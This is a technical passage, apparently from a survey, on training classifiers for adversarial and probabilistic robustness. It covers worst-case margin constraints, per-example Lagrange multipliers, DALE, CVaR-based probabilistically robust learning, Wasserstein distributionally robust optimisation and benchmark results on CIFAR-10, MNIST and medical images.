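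$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} y\big(w\cdot(x+\delta)+b\big)=y(w\cdot x+b)-\varepsilon\|w\|_1,$$

where $\|w\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of the weights. If this number is positive, the classifier is correct under every allowed perturbation. One inequality per example has replaced infinitely many. The worst perturbation is also the same for all examples with the same label, and the fast gradient sign method finds it in a single step.

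The term $\varepsilon\|w\|_1$ can be large even when $\varepsilon$ is small. If an image has 3,072 colour values, the weights have an average absolute value of 0.1 and the budget is 8/255, an attacker can shift the score by about 9.6. Under an $\ell_2$ budget, the same argument gives $\varepsilon\|w\|_2$, which uses the Euclidean length of $w$ instead of the sum of its absolute values.

Robust versions of the support vector machine, a linear classifier that puts its boundary as far as possible from the training points, use this calculation. *Robust SVM Optimization in Banach spaces* (2022) replaces a constraint that must hold for every perturbation with one for the worst case. *Gap Safe Screening Rules for Fast Training of Robust Support Vector Machines* (2026) treats each training point as a ball whose radius is that point's perturbation budget. Its method uses a soft margin, meaning that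 training penalizes points on the wrong side of the margin instead of forbidding them, which turns the hard constraint back into a sum of losses.

### When no classifier meets the constraint

A one-dimensional example shows when the hard constraint has a solution. Two negative points lie at −1 and −0.2, and two positive points lie at 0.3 and 1. The classifier labels everything below a threshold negative and everything above it positive. An attacker can move each point by up to $\varepsilon$.

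Only the two inner points matter. The attacker can push the negative one up to $-0.2+\varepsilon$ and the positive one down to $0.3-\varepsilon$, and the threshold must lie between these positions. Such a threshold exists if $-0.2+\varepsilon<0.3-\varepsilon$, which means $\varepsilon<0.25$. At $\varepsilon=0.2$, any threshold between 0 and 0.1 works.

At $\varepsilon=0.3$, an attacker can move the negative inner point as far as 0.1 and the positive one as far as 0, so either can end up at 0.05. A robust classifier would then have to give the input 0.05 both labels, which no classifier can do, however complex. *Calculating Radius of Robust Feasibility of Uncertain Linear Conic Programs* (2020) studies the same limit for support vector machines, as the range of perturbation sizes for which a robust solution exists.

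An averaged objective still has a best solution at $\varepsilon=0.3$. A threshold at 0.2 classifies all four unmodified points correctly and three of them correctly under attack, which is the highest robust accuracy available. It fails on the point at 0.3, which the attacker can move down to 0. That may be enough for someone who needs good average performance, but the hard constraint can't be satisfied on these data with this budget.

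Minimising the average adversarial cross-entropy of a linear classifier on these four points puts the threshold at about 0.04, where an attacker can push both inner points across. This leaves only two of the four points robustly correct, rather than three, because two slightly wrong answers give a lower average loss than one that is more clearly wrong.

The constraint can also be infeasible because the model is too simple. If the points were labelled negative, positive and negative in order, no single threshold could separate the two classes even without an attacker, though a more flexible classifier could. When a trained network violates its constraints, it may be hard to tell whether the perturbation sets overlap, the network has too little capacity, or the optimiser failed to find an existing solution.

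When the hard constraint is feasible, minimising an average can eventually satisfy it too. Feng and Paudice (2026), in *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes*, study gradient descent on the summed adversarial cross-entropy of linear classifiers, using the $\varepsilon\|w\|_1$ formula. They prove that if some linear classifier withstands every allowed perturbation of every training example, then for any constant step size the direction of $w$ converges to the one with the largest worst-case margin. The summed loss tends to zero, so each example's loss does too, and every example eventually meets its constraint.

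Convergence can be very slow. After $t$ steps, the error in the direction shrinks only in proportion to $\ln\ln t/\ln t$, which falls from 0.19 at a million steps to 0.12 at a trillion. Feng and Paudice also show that for any number of steps, there is a dataset on which the loss is still well above its minimum after that many steps. So even for linear classifiers, no fixed number of steps on the averaged objective guarantees that the constraint will hold for every dataset.

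### One multiplier per example

Training can target the hard constraint directly by giving each constraint a multiplier, a weight that grows while the example's loss is above the cap and shrinks once it is below. For the pure feasibility problem, this gives a game between the weights $\theta$ and the multipliers $\lambda_i$:

$$\min_\theta\;\max_{\lambda\ge 0}\;\sum_i\lambda_i\big(a_i(\theta)-c\big).$$

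If any example exceeds the cap, raising its multiplier increases the sum without limit. The sum therefore stays bounded only if the weights meet every constraint. In optimisation, the weights are called primal variables and the multipliers dual variables, which gives primal-dual training its name.

Each image has far too many allowed perturbations to give each one its own multiplier. Taking the maximum over perturbations first leaves one multiplier per image. When even that is too many, a small network can predict the multipliers. However, *Neural Slack Variables for Shape Constraints* (2026) reports that earlier research found that a multiplier network with too little capacity in effect enforces averages of the constraints rather than each one.

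Ramirez, Hounie and colleagues (2025), in *Feasible Learning*, train neural networks with one multiplier per example, though they constrain the standard loss and leave out the attacker. Writing $g_i$ for whichever loss has the cap, they alternate two updates:

$$\lambda_i\leftarrow\max\big(0,\;\lambda_i+\eta\,(g_i-c)\big),\qquad \theta\leftarrow\theta-\eta_\theta\sum_i\lambda_i\nabla_\theta g_i .$$

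The weight update is the one from ordinary training, except that each example's gradient counts in proportion to its multiplier. Suppose that the cap is 0.5, the step size $\eta$ is 0.5 and three examples start with multipliers of 1:

| Example | Loss | Multiplier after one update | Multiplier after seven updates, if the loss stays the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.2 | 0.85 | 0 |
| Borderline | 0.6 | 1.05 | 1.35 |
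| Hard | 2.5 | 2.00 | 8.00 |

After seven updates, the hard example has 86% of the total weight and the easy one has none. A cap on the average loss would use a single multiplier for all three examples. The average loss is 1.1, so that multiplier would also rise, but it would add as much weight to the easy example as to the hard one. *Position* (2025), which argues for constraints over fixed penalties in deep learning, also points out that multipliers let training find the trade-off between objective and constraints, so the developer doesn't have to guess it beforehand.

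The method extends to perturbations if $g_i$ is the adversarial loss. Each training step would attack the example, compare the resulting loss with the cap and adjust the multiplier. Most of the computation would go to the attack, since storing and updating the multipliers takes little. But if the attack misses the worst perturbation, the multiplier may fall to zero while the example is still vulnerable.

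### Slack for infeasible problems

If an example can't meet its cap, its multiplier never stops growing, and it can eventually destabilise training. Ramirez and colleagues deal with this by giving every example a slack variable $u_i$, an allowance for exceeding the cap, and making the allowances as small as possible:

$$\min_{\theta,\,u\ge0}\;\frac{\alpha}{2}\sum_i u_i^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad g_i(\theta)\le c+u_i\ \text{ for every } i.$$

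This adds a decay term to the multiplier update, which becomes $\lambda_i\leftarrow\max(0,\lambda_i+\eta(g_i-c-\lambda_i/\alpha))$. If an example's loss stays 0.2 above the cap and $\alpha=10$, its multiplier now settles at 2 instead of growing without bound.

If every constraint is feasible, the best slack is zero and nothing changes. Otherwise the problem is equivalent to minimising the sum of squared excesses,

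$$\frac{\alpha}{2}\sum_i\max\big(0,\;g_i(\theta)-c\big)^2,$$

and examples can again trade off against one another. Two excesses of 0.1 cost half as much as one of 0.2, so training may break two constraints slightly in order to avoid breaking one by more. With slack, a developer who needs the hard guarantee must therefore check afterwards whether any $u_i$ is above zero.

### Results with per-example multipliers

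Ramirez and colleagues first checked that networks can learn from constraints alone, with no average loss to minimise. They capped the loss on each CIFAR-10 training image at 0.51, which requires the network to give the correct label a probability of at least 60%. Test accuracy was 92%, compared with 93% for ordinary training. They also trained without multipliers, by directly minimising the squares of the amounts by which losses exceeded the cap. In theory this solves the same problem as training with slack, but test accuracy was only 88%, so the result also depends on the optimisation method.

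Per-example constraints were expected to help most on the examples with the highest loss, often called the tail of the loss distribution. The conditional value at risk measures performance there by averaging the loss over a chosen share of the worst cases, such as the worst 5%. When an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 language model was fine-tuned to prefer the better of two answers, per-example constraints produced fewer very high losses than ordinary training and a lower conditional value at risk at every share. Ordinary training did better on easy examples.

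The evidence from estimating people's ages in photographs is weaker. The researchers deliberately set the cap to zero, which was infeasible because some photographs appeared more than once with different ages. Without slack, the constrained method did worse than ordinary training on the quantity it was meant to limit, with a largest squared error on the training set of 0.87 against 0.37, in units of normalised age. With slack and a well-chosen $\alpha$, this error fell to 0.30. Constraining each training example did little to reduce the largest error on test photographs, which was between 10.78 and 11.42 for all the slack settings, against 11.11 for ordinary training.

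None of these experiments used adversarial perturbations. They support the claim that multipliers can shift training towards hard examples, but they don't show whether this works when an attacker keeps changing the examples during training.

In *Every Sample Counts*, Hounie, Boero and Ribeiro (2026) fine-tune small language models with a constraint on each example. In their safety experiment, the probability the model gives to a refusal must meet a minimum on every unsafe training prompt and stay within a maximum on every safe one. Subject to these constraints, training aims to keep the model close to a helpful reference model. Each training example has its own multiplier, and an extra quadratic term helps with the irregular loss surfaces of neural networks.

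Over the worst 5% of test cases in the safety task, the violation measure averaged 0.09 with per-example constraints, 0.31 with a cap on the average across examples and 0.32 with a fixed penalty. In a task of ranking search passages, the three figures were 2.4, 120 and 105. In the ranking task, tightening the cap or increasing the penalty lowered typical losses but left the largest ones almost unchanged.

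The safety model refused all the held-out unsafe prompts in one dataset, while its win rate on ordinary instructions fell by 5%. Other methods lost 9% to reach the same refusal rate. On a second dataset, an automatic judge rated 96% of the model's responses harmless. The constraints covered only the prompts as written. An attacker would reword a prompt until the model complied, so a robust constraint would have to cover every allowed rewording. Neither Hounie and colleagues nor Ramirez and colleagues combine per-example multipliers with a search over perturbations.

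### Capping the average adversarial loss

Chamon and Ribeiro developed a general theory of learning under constraints, which allows caps on averages and on individual examples. They prove that, for bounded losses, any class of classifiers that can be learned from finitely many samples without constraints can also be learned with them. Learning with constraints here means finding, with high probability, a classifier that is approximately optimal and approximately satisfies the constraints.

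For a per-example constraint, "approximately feasible" means the constraint holds on all inputs except a set of small probability. More training data can shrink this set, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that it becomes empty. Even a classifier that meets the hard constraint on every training example is therefore guaranteed to meet it on almost all new inputs, but not on every input an attacker might find.

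Their robustness experiment caps the average adversarial loss, a constraint that needs only one multiplier. They trained a network on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small greyscale images of clothing. With ordinary training, it had 93.5% standard accuracy but misclassified every test image under a PGD attack that changed each pixel by up to 4% of its range. The cap made the network more robust but lowered its standard accuracy. When training used a single limit on pixel changes, accuracy still fell sharply as the attack grew stronger. Drawing the limit at random during training made the decline more gradual.

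Chamon, Paternain and colleagues (2021), in *Constrained Learning with Non-Convex Losses*, repeated the approach on CIFAR-10 with perturbation budgets of 1% and 2% of the pixel range. The larger budget is about 5/255, below the usual 8/255. They report better standard accuracy than adversarial training and considerably more robustness than ordinary training. In one run, the multiplier rose above 200 early on, so that the adversarial loss dominated training, and ended between 0 and 0.5. With a fixed penalty, that weight would have stayed constant throughout. The method needed two to five times as many passes through the data as adversarial training.

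To find out why so little pressure from the constraint was enough at the end of training, they continued training the constrained network on standard loss alone. It lost some robustness but remained more robust than a network trained on standard loss from a random start. The constraint had apparently led the weights to a region where networks have both low standard loss and some robustness.

The theory behind these runs does not guarantee that the final network meets the cap. Chamon and colleagues prove that their algorithm closely estimates the best achievable loss, but not that the final network attains it. They also prove that a network picked at random from those produced during training approximately meets the cap, again on average. In practice, developers use the final network, so they have to check whether it meets the cap.

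### DALE and the standard cap

Robey and colleagues' method for the standard cap, DALE (dual adversarial learning), samples perturbations instead of searching for the single worst one. For a fixed classifier, as a distribution of perturbations concentrates on the worst ones, the average loss approaches the largest loss over the perturbation set. So one can look for a distribution that favors high-loss perturbations and train on draws from it.

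The best distribution in their analysis gives zero probability to perturbations whose loss is below some level and weights the rest by how far their loss exceeds it. Since that level is hard to compute, DALE sets it to zero and is meant to draw each perturbation with a probability proportional to its loss. Sampling exactly this way would approximate the worst case poorly. If one perturbation out of 1,000 has a loss of 3 and the others have a loss of 0.1, the average loss under this distribution is about 0.18.

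In practice DALE moves much closer to the maximum, because its sampler resembles PGD. Training goes as follows.

1. For each image in a batch, take several steps of the form
$$\delta\leftarrow\Pi_\Delta\Big[\delta+\eta\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_\delta\log\ell(f_\theta(x+\delta),y)+\sqrt{2\eta T}\,\xi\big)\Big],$$
where $\Pi_\Delta$ projects back into the perturbation set, $\xi$ is random noise and $T$ sets its strength.
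2. Update the weights to lower the loss on the perturbed images plus $\nu$ times the loss on the unmodified images.
3. After a pass through the data, raise the multiplier $\nu$ if the average standard loss is above $\rho$, and lower it, though never below zero, if the average is below $\rho$.

With $T=0$, the first step is ordinary PGD. For CIFAR-10, Robey and colleagues set the noise coefficient to 0.0001 and found that robustness began to decline above that value. Noise this small can change the sign only where the gradient is tiny, which suggests that sampling contributes little to the results.

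The CIFAR-10 experiments also depart from the problem as written by using the TRADES divergence for the perturbed images. This divergence measures how far a perturbation moves the network's predicted probabilities. It would be zero for a network that gave every image the same probabilities, so the cap on standard loss also has to keep the predictions accurate.

All the networks in the table have the same architecture, and the attacks are 20-step PGD with a budget of 8/255.

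| Training method | Standard accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 94.0% | 0.01% |
| Adversarial training | 83.8% | 48.1% |
| TRADES | 80.7% | 49.6% |
| DALE, ρ = 0.1 | 93.0% | 1.5% |
| DALE, ρ = 0.3 | 88.7% | 31.2% |
| DALE, ρ = 0.5 | 86.0% | 48.4% |
| DALE, ρ = 0.7 | 85.3% | 50.3% |
| DALE, ρ = 1.1 | 82.1% | 51.7% |
| DALE, fixed weight ν = 0.1 | 86.4% | 49.5% |

With the cap at 0.1, the network keeps nearly all its standard accuracy but has almost no robustness. Loosening the cap increases robustness and lowers standard accuracy. At 0.7, DALE has higher standard accuracy and robustness than adversarial training and TRADES, although each of those was tested at only one trade-off setting. An epoch of DALE took about 420 seconds, compared with 288 for adversarial training and 28 for ordinary training.

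These robust accuracies are probably too high, because the paper tested only against PGD and the fast gradient sign method, not the stronger AutoAttack. The comparison also has some noise. For a cap of 0.8, the paper gives a standard accuracy of 85.0% in one place and 83.8% in another, a difference as large as some of the gaps between methods.

The last row of the table is evidence on whether the constraint itself helps. Robey and colleagues reran DALE with fixed weights from 0.1 to 1.0 and concluded that its strong results depend on updating the multiplier. But the run with a fixed weight of 0.1 beats the constrained run at $\rho=0.5$ on both standard and robust accuracy. The runs with the highest robust accuracy are constrained, but their standard accuracy is lower. A fixed weight below 0.1 would have emphasized robustness more and might have matched them, but Robey and colleagues did not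 test one.

The theoretical case for the multiplier is stronger. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) notes that the solution of the multiplier problem is provably related to the original constrained problem, whereas a weight chosen by hand is not. For the standard cap, that relation concerns the average loss on unmodified images and does not limit the adversarial loss of any single image.

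## The case for expected and probabilistic robustness

The worst perturbation of an image matters most when someone is looking for it. A dirty lens, a noisy sensor or a badly focused microscope changes images in ways that don't depend on what would fool the classifier, and may never produce that perturbation. For accidents like these, how often the classifier fails matters more than whether the worst perturbation would fool it.

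Zhao (2025), in *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning*, links worst-case robustness to security, and probabilistic robustness to safety and reliability. Safety engineers already work with failure rates. For a nuclear plant's emergency shutdown system, they estimate the probability that it fails when needed, and accept a low but nonzero probability. They can use a classifier's failure probability in such a calculation, but not the mere existence of a harmful perturbation. Zhao cautions that safety is a property of the whole system, including its backups and human oversight, and that researchers still lack a rigorous way to derive the system's failure rate from the classifier's.

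Supporters of this view also object that robust accuracy counts a model as wrong on an image if even one rare perturbation fools it. In *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, Robey and colleagues cite evidence that harmful perturbations occupy regions of small volume, and argue that adversarial training overcompensates for these rare events.

Averages are also easier to measure and optimize. If an evaluator draws 10,000 random perturbations of an image and counts the errors, then by Hoeffding's inequality the observed failure rate is within 1.4 percentage points of the true one with 95% confidence, whatever the number of pixels or the design of the network. A failed search for an adversarial example provides no such margin of error. Evaluators can also use an average to rank classifiers that all violate the per-example constraint, and training can lower the average gradually.

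### Defining probabilistic robustness

Webb, Rainforth and colleagues gave the first formal definition in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (2018). Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir (2026), in *Probabilistic Adversarial Training*, restate it using the network's scores $z_k$, one for each class $k$. The quantity

$$s(x')=\max_{k\ne y}\big[z_k(x')-z_y(x')\big]$$

is negative when the correct class has the highest score. If $r$ is the distribution of perturbations, the probabilistic robustness of one input is

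$$\mathrm{PR}(x)=\mathbb{P}_{\delta\sim r}\big[s(x+\delta)<0\big].$$

Simple sampling estimates this probability well unless failures are very rare. Measuring a probability of one in a billion directly would take many billions of draws, so Webb and colleagues used adaptive multi-level splitting. This method starts with random perturbations and keeps those with the highest $s$, for example the top tenth. It then makes small random changes to the ones it kept to generate new perturbations, without letting $s$ fall below the level already reached. It repeats these steps until $s$ reaches zero. If that takes nine rounds and each round keeps a tenth, the estimated failure probability is $0.1^9$, or one in a billion.

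There are two ways to turn the results for individual images into one figure for the classifier. The average of $\mathrm{PR}(x)$ over all images is simply accuracy on randomly perturbed images, the mildest of the three levels. The alternative is to set a tolerance $\tau$ and count the images that meet it:

$$\mathbb{P}_{(x,y)}\big[\mathrm{PR}(x)\ge 1-\tau\big].$$

Robey and colleagues use quantile accuracy, the share of images on which a classifier fails under no more than a set fraction of perturbations, called the tolerance. It can differ greatly from average accuracy over all perturbations. Suppose one classifier fails under 1% of the perturbations of every image, while another fails under all perturbations of 1% of the images and under none for the rest. Both have an average accuracy of 99%. With a tolerance of 0.5%, the first classifier's quantile accuracy is 0% and the second's is 99%.

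### Between the average and the maximum

Training needs a loss that lies between the average over perturbations and the worst case. Rice, Bair and colleagues proposed a family of such losses in *Robustness Between the Worst and Average Case* (2021). For a number $q\ge 1$, their objective is

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\big(\mathbb{E}_{\delta\sim r}\,\ell(f(x+\delta),y)^q\big)^{1/q}\Big].$$

The inner expression is called the $L^q$ norm of the loss. Raising losses to a power gives the large ones more influence. For example, an image might have 1,000 equally likely perturbations, one with a loss of 3 and the others with a loss of 0.1. At $q=1$ the formula gives the ordinary average, 0.10. It gives 1.50 at $q=10$ and 2.80 at $q=100$, and approaches the maximum of 3 as $q$ grows.

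Robey and colleagues criticize this family for two reasons. The norm is hard to compute during training because, for large $q$, it depends on perturbations that random sampling rarely finds. The value of $q$ also has no clear meaning for the user. Someone who wants a classifier to withstand 99% of perturbations can't tell whether to set $q$ to 10 or 1,000.

Their own objective starts from the tolerance. For each example, it takes the smallest number $u$ that the loss exceeds with probability at most $\tau$, which is the $1-\tau$ quantile of the loss, and averages these numbers over examples:

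$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\min\big\{u:\;\mathbb{P}_{\delta\sim r}[\ell(f_\theta(x+\delta),y)>u]\le\tau\big\}\Big].$$

This is the epigraph form of adversarial training, except that the bound $u$ need not hold for a share $\tau$ of the perturbations. At $\tau=1\%$, the image in the example has a quantile of 0.1, because its one bad perturbation has a probability below 1%.

With $\tau=0$, the bound must cover all perturbations except a set with zero probability. This is slightly weaker than the worst case, because any single point has zero probability under a continuous distribution, so the bound can exclude a point that an attacker could pick.

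### Training on the worst share

Quantiles are awkward to minimise, because they ignore how bad the losses above them are and can change abruptly. Robey and colleagues replace the quantile with the conditional value at risk. An earlier use of this measure averaged the loss over the worst examples; here it averages over the worst share $\tau$ of the perturbations of one image. It is never below the quantile, and it has a convenient formula:

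$$\mathrm{CVaR}=\min_u\Big\{u+\tfrac1\tau\,\mathbb{E}_{\delta\sim r}\big[\max(0,\,\ell(f_\theta(x+\delta),y)-u)\big]\Big\}.$$

In the example, the worst 1% of perturbations are the one with loss 3 and nine others with loss 0.1, so their average loss is 0.39.

1. For each image in a batch, draw $M$ random perturbations and compute their losses.
2. Raise the image's threshold $u$ if more than a share $\tau$ of the losses reach it, and lower it if fewer do. Repeat with fresh draws.
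3. Update the weights to lower the losses that exceed the threshold, ignoring the rest.

Finding $u$ is a convex problem for any network, so the search can't get stuck on a poor local solution as PGD can. Robey and colleagues also say the method needs considerably less computation than adversarial training, but that depends on the settings. With 20 draws and ten threshold adjustments, both within the range they tried, each image needs 200 passes through the network.

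In practice, $\tau$ loses part of its meaning as a tolerance. Robey and colleagues tried training values from 0.01 to 4 and found that larger values tended to give better quantile accuracy, perhaps because training is unstable at small ones. Values above 1 cannot be read as tolerances, because a share of perturbations cannot exceed 1. A user who wants robustness to 99% of perturbations must therefore tune $\tau$ by experiment, much like $q$.

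### What the theorems assume

Robey and colleagues prove that, in one setting, probabilistic robustness barely reduces standard accuracy in high dimensions. Inputs from two classes follow Gaussian distributions with means $\mu$ and $-\mu$ and a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. The classifier is linear, and the noise is uniform over an $\ell_2$ ball whose radius $\varepsilon$ is smaller than the length of $\mu$.

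A linear boundary near an input cuts a cap off this ball, and the perturbations in the cap are the harmful ones. An input passes if the cap holds at most a share $\tau$ of the volume. In $d$ dimensions, this requires a distance from the boundary of about

$$v_\tau\approx\frac{\varepsilon}{\sqrt d}\,\Phi^{-1}(1-\tau),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the quantile function of the standard normal distribution. For the 3,072 colour values of a CIFAR-10 image and a tolerance of 1%, the distance is about 4% of $\varepsilon$. Withstanding every perturbation requires a distance of the full $\varepsilon$.

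The theorem shows that the gap between the lowest achievable rate of probabilistic failure and the lowest achievable standard error shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt d$ for any fixed tolerance above zero, but doesn't shrink at zero tolerance. With equally common classes, $\|\mu\|=2$, $\varepsilon=1$ and $d=3{,}072$, the best classifier has a standard error of 2.3%. It fails the 1% tolerance test on 2.5% of inputs and the worst-case test on 15.9%.

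But when the classes are equally common, the same boundary is optimal by all three measures, so even worst-case robustness does not reduce standard accuracy here. The figures differ because some tests are harder than others. Random noise in thousands of dimensions hardly changes a linear score, so even a tolerance of one in a billion requires a distance from the boundary of only about 11% of $\varepsilon$. When one class is more common, the robust boundary moves away from the most accurate one, and a tolerance keeps that move small.

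Robey and colleagues also prove that worst-case learning can need more training data than learning with a tolerance. For any threshold $\tau_0$ below one half, they construct a set of classifiers for which worst-case learning needs a number of examples proportional to $\log_2(1/\tau_0)$, while learning with a tolerance between $\tau_0$ and $1-\tau_0$ needs only a constant number, as ordinary learning does. The theorem uses zero-one loss and noise that has a density over the whole perturbation set.

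The classifiers in the construction differ only in tiny regions around a few widely separated points. Worst-case learning has to distinguish between them because each region contains a harmful perturbation. With the tolerance, the regions are too small to affect the score, so the learner can choose any of the classifiers. The result proves that such problems exist but doesn't show that image classification is one of them. For a $\tau_0$ of one in a million, the logarithm is only about 20.

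### Results on CIFAR-10

Robey and colleagues tested their method with uniform noise and a perturbation budget of 8/255. In the table, a tolerance of 1% means that an image counts as correct if the model correctly classifies at least 99% of its perturbed versions.

| Training method | Standard accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Quantile accuracy, 10% tolerance | Quantile accuracy, 1% tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
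| Ordinary training | 94.38% | 1.25% | 86.35% | 79.17% |
| Training on random noise | 94.21% | 1.08% | 86.35% | 79.19% |
| Rice and colleagues' $L^q$ method | 85.07% | 3.24% | 79.50% | 74.76% |
| Adversarial training | 84.38% | 47.07% | 83.18% | 82.32% |
| DALE | 84.83% | 50.02% | 83.77% | 82.90% |
| Probabilistically robust learning | 93.82% | 0.71% | 91.45% | 88.55% |

The paper's method keeps nearly all the standard accuracy of ordinary training and has the best quantile accuracy. At 1% tolerance it leads DALE by 5.65 points, slightly less than the "more than six" stated in the paper's text. Under PGD attack, its accuracy is even lower than that of ordinary training. Its advantage also depends on the dataset. On MNIST, it beats adversarial training by only 0.2 points at 1% tolerance (98.54% to 98.34%), while its accuracy under PGD is 26.03%, compared with 94.45% for adversarial training.

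Quantile accuracy is an estimate. With 100 draws per image, an image that fails under 2% of all perturbations has a 40% chance of passing a test that allows failure on at most 1% of draws.

*PRBench* appears to contradict these results. Zhang and colleagues evaluated 13 training methods on 229 models and seven datasets, and found that adversarial training usually improves probabilistic robustness more than methods designed for that purpose. They describe this improvement as coming "for free" with adversarial training, but say that training for probabilistic robustness does not bring adversarial robustness in the same way. But the methods designed for probabilistic robustness had higher standard accuracy and a smaller gap between training and test performance.

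Much of the disagreement may come from how each measure treats ordinary errors. In the table above, an image that the network already gets wrong will usually fail the tolerance test too, so a network with higher standard accuracy has an advantage. Dividing quantile accuracy by standard accuracy largely removes that advantage. At 1% tolerance, this ratio is 97.6% for adversarial training and 94.4% for Robey and colleagues' method. Adversarial training therefore makes fewer correct predictions than their method, but the ones it makes are more stable. For a user who faces only accidental noise, the unadjusted figure is the relevant one, because an error does the same harm whether or not noise caused it.

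### Adversarial training for probabilistic robustness

Since adversarial training helps against random noise, researchers have tried adapting it. Zhao proposes that the inner search look for an adversarial example at the centre of the largest ball that contains only inputs the model gets wrong, instead of the perturbation with the highest loss. Training on that example should remove more harmful perturbations at once than training on a high but narrow peak in the loss. Zhang and colleagues found in their benchmark that a method of this kind combined the strengths of both approaches but took longer to train.

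Probabilistic adversarial training, which Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir introduced in September 2026, starts from a bound on the failure probability. Since a misclassified input has a cross-entropy loss of at least $\ln 2$, frequent failures under noise imply a high average loss. In its simplest form, the bound is

$$\mathrm{PR}(x)\ge 1-\frac{\mathbb{E}_{\delta\sim r}\big[\ell(f(x+\delta),y)\big]}{\ln 2}.$$

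For instance, an average loss of 0.07 under noise guarantees a probabilistic robustness of about 90%. Strictly applied, this reasoning implies training on random noise, but the practical method is closer to adversarial training. It takes 100 noisy gradient steps to find perturbations that combine a high loss with a small distance from the original image. It then weights each perturbed image in the batch in proportion to $e^{-\beta\ell}$, which reduces the influence of extreme cases.

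On CIFAR-10, a ResNet-18 trained this way kept 80.62% of its correct predictions under the strongest noise tested, compared with 77.03% for standard adversarial training. That noise had a scale of 0.2 on a pixel range from 0 to 1, well above the usual attack budget of about 0.03. Standard accuracy was almost the same, at 82.44% compared with 82.00%, but accuracy under PGD was much lower, at 32.53% compared with 45.80%. The method had the best probabilistic robustness in all 16 comparisons across two datasets, two architectures and four noise levels, but it led the next-best method by less than one percentage point in 11 of them.

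Zhang and colleagues credit part of the gain to the weights. Removing the weights lowered the 80.62% figure to 79.81%, and a corresponding figure on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, from 67.12% to 63.98%. But they set $\beta$ to 0.001, so even an image with a loss 5 higher gets only 0.5% less weight. Such a small change is unlikely to have caused a three-point gain, and repeated training runs would show how much of the difference is due to chance.

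### One budget for the whole distribution

Distributionally robust optimisation relaxes the worst case in another way, by limiting only the average size of the perturbations across examples. An attacker still chooses the perturbations deliberately, and can leave some images unchanged in order to perturb others more.

Suppose four images lie at distances of 0.5, 1.2, 1.5 and 5 from the decision boundary. An attacker who may move each image by at most 1 can push only the nearest across. If the limit is instead an average squared distance of 1, the squared distances may total 4. For the first three images they total $0.25+1.44+2.25=3.94$, so the attacker can push three of the four across.

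Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, express this with the Wasserstein distance $W(P,P_0)$, the lowest average cost of moving the examples in one distribution so that they form another. If $P_0$ is the data distribution and $b$ the budget, the training problem is

$$\min_\theta\;\sup_{P:\,W(P,P_0)\le b}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\big[\ell(f_\theta(x),y)\big].$$

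When the cost is squared distance, this attacker can do everything that an attacker limited to a distance of $\sqrt b$ on each image can do, and more. The resulting loss is therefore at least as high as the expected adversarial loss for that limit. But it is still an average, so a low value doesn't rule out failures on particular images.

Solving the problem directly is too hard for neural networks. Sinha and colleagues drop the fixed budget and charge the attacker a price $\gamma$ for distance instead, which turns the loss on each example into

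$$\phi_\gamma(x,y)=\max_{x'}\big\{\ell(f_\theta(x'),y)-\gamma\|x'-x\|_2^2\big\}.$$

The penalty on perturbation size makes the inner search reliable. If the loss can curve upwards only so sharply, subtracting a steep enough quadratic penalty leaves a function with a single peak, which gradient ascent will find. This requires a smooth network, so Sinha and colleagues avoid the common ReLU units, which have a kink at zero. It also requires a large penalty, which corresponds to a small perturbation budget. With a small penalty, the method loses its guarantee and becomes a heuristic like PGD training.

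They also derive a certificate, but for the average loss and not for individual inputs. With high probability, for every budget $b$ and price $\gamma$,

$$\sup_{P:\,W(P,P_0)\le b}\mathbb{E}_P[\ell]\;\le\;\gamma b+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\phi_\gamma(x_i,y_i)+\epsilon_n .$$

The error term $\epsilon_n$ shrinks as the number of training examples $n$ grows, but it increases with model complexity. Sinha and colleagues concede that this term may make the bound too large for security-critical applications, and they omit it when they plot the certificate.

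On MNIST, the single-peak condition held for 98% of the training images. All the training methods in the comparison reached at least 99% standard accuracy, and Sinha and colleagues' method matched or beat the others against imperceptible attacks. It did worse when the attacker could make large changes to the images.

### Choosing the noise

How informative a probabilistic robustness figure is depends on the noise distribution used to compute it. Uniform noise is convenient, but it differs from the image corruption that equipment faults cause. In *Probabilistic Robustness in Medical Image Classification*, Zhang, Khastgir and Zhao (2026) tested two networks on PathMNIST, which contains 107,180 images of colorectal tissue in nine classes. They applied six kinds of corruption, including blur and changes in brightness.

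The smaller network, ResNet-18, had a standard accuracy of 90.68%, but its probabilistic robustness was 66.03% under defocus and 40.20% under motion blur. The larger ResNet-50 had higher standard accuracy and a higher probabilistic robustness under defocus, 72.32%, but its robustness under motion blur was still only 40.74%. Nobody attacked these networks, so the results support the claim that accidental failures should be tested separately. They don't show how often a hospital's system would fail, because the researchers adapted the corruptions from general image benchmarks rather than measuring them on hospital equipment.

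An evaluator who doesn't know the real distribution can look for an unfavourable one. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness*, define a conservative measure as the lowest probabilistic robustness over a whole set $\mathcal R$ of distributions within the perturbation budget:

$$\mathrm{NPPR}(x)=\inf_{r\in\mathcal R}\;\mathbb{P}_{\delta\sim r}\big[f(x+\delta)=y\big].$$

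To estimate it, they train a small network to generate noise that fools a fixed classifier. The noise comes from a mixture of Gaussians, which may be the same for every image or depend on the image, its label or both. The table shows the results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, as percentages of the images that the ResNet-18 classifies correctly without noise.

| Noise or attack | Budget 4/255 | Budget 8/255 | Budget 16/255 |
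|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform noise | 99.71% | 99.30% | 97.26% |
| Learned, same for all images | 97.51% | 91.10% | 73.25% |
| Learned, varies with label | 95.57% | 86.51% | 64.88% |
| Learned, varies with image | 98.67% | 95.01% | 84.17% |
| Learned, varies with both | 96.77% | 90.98% | 76.27% |
| PGD attack | 34.91% | 6.33% | 0.05% |

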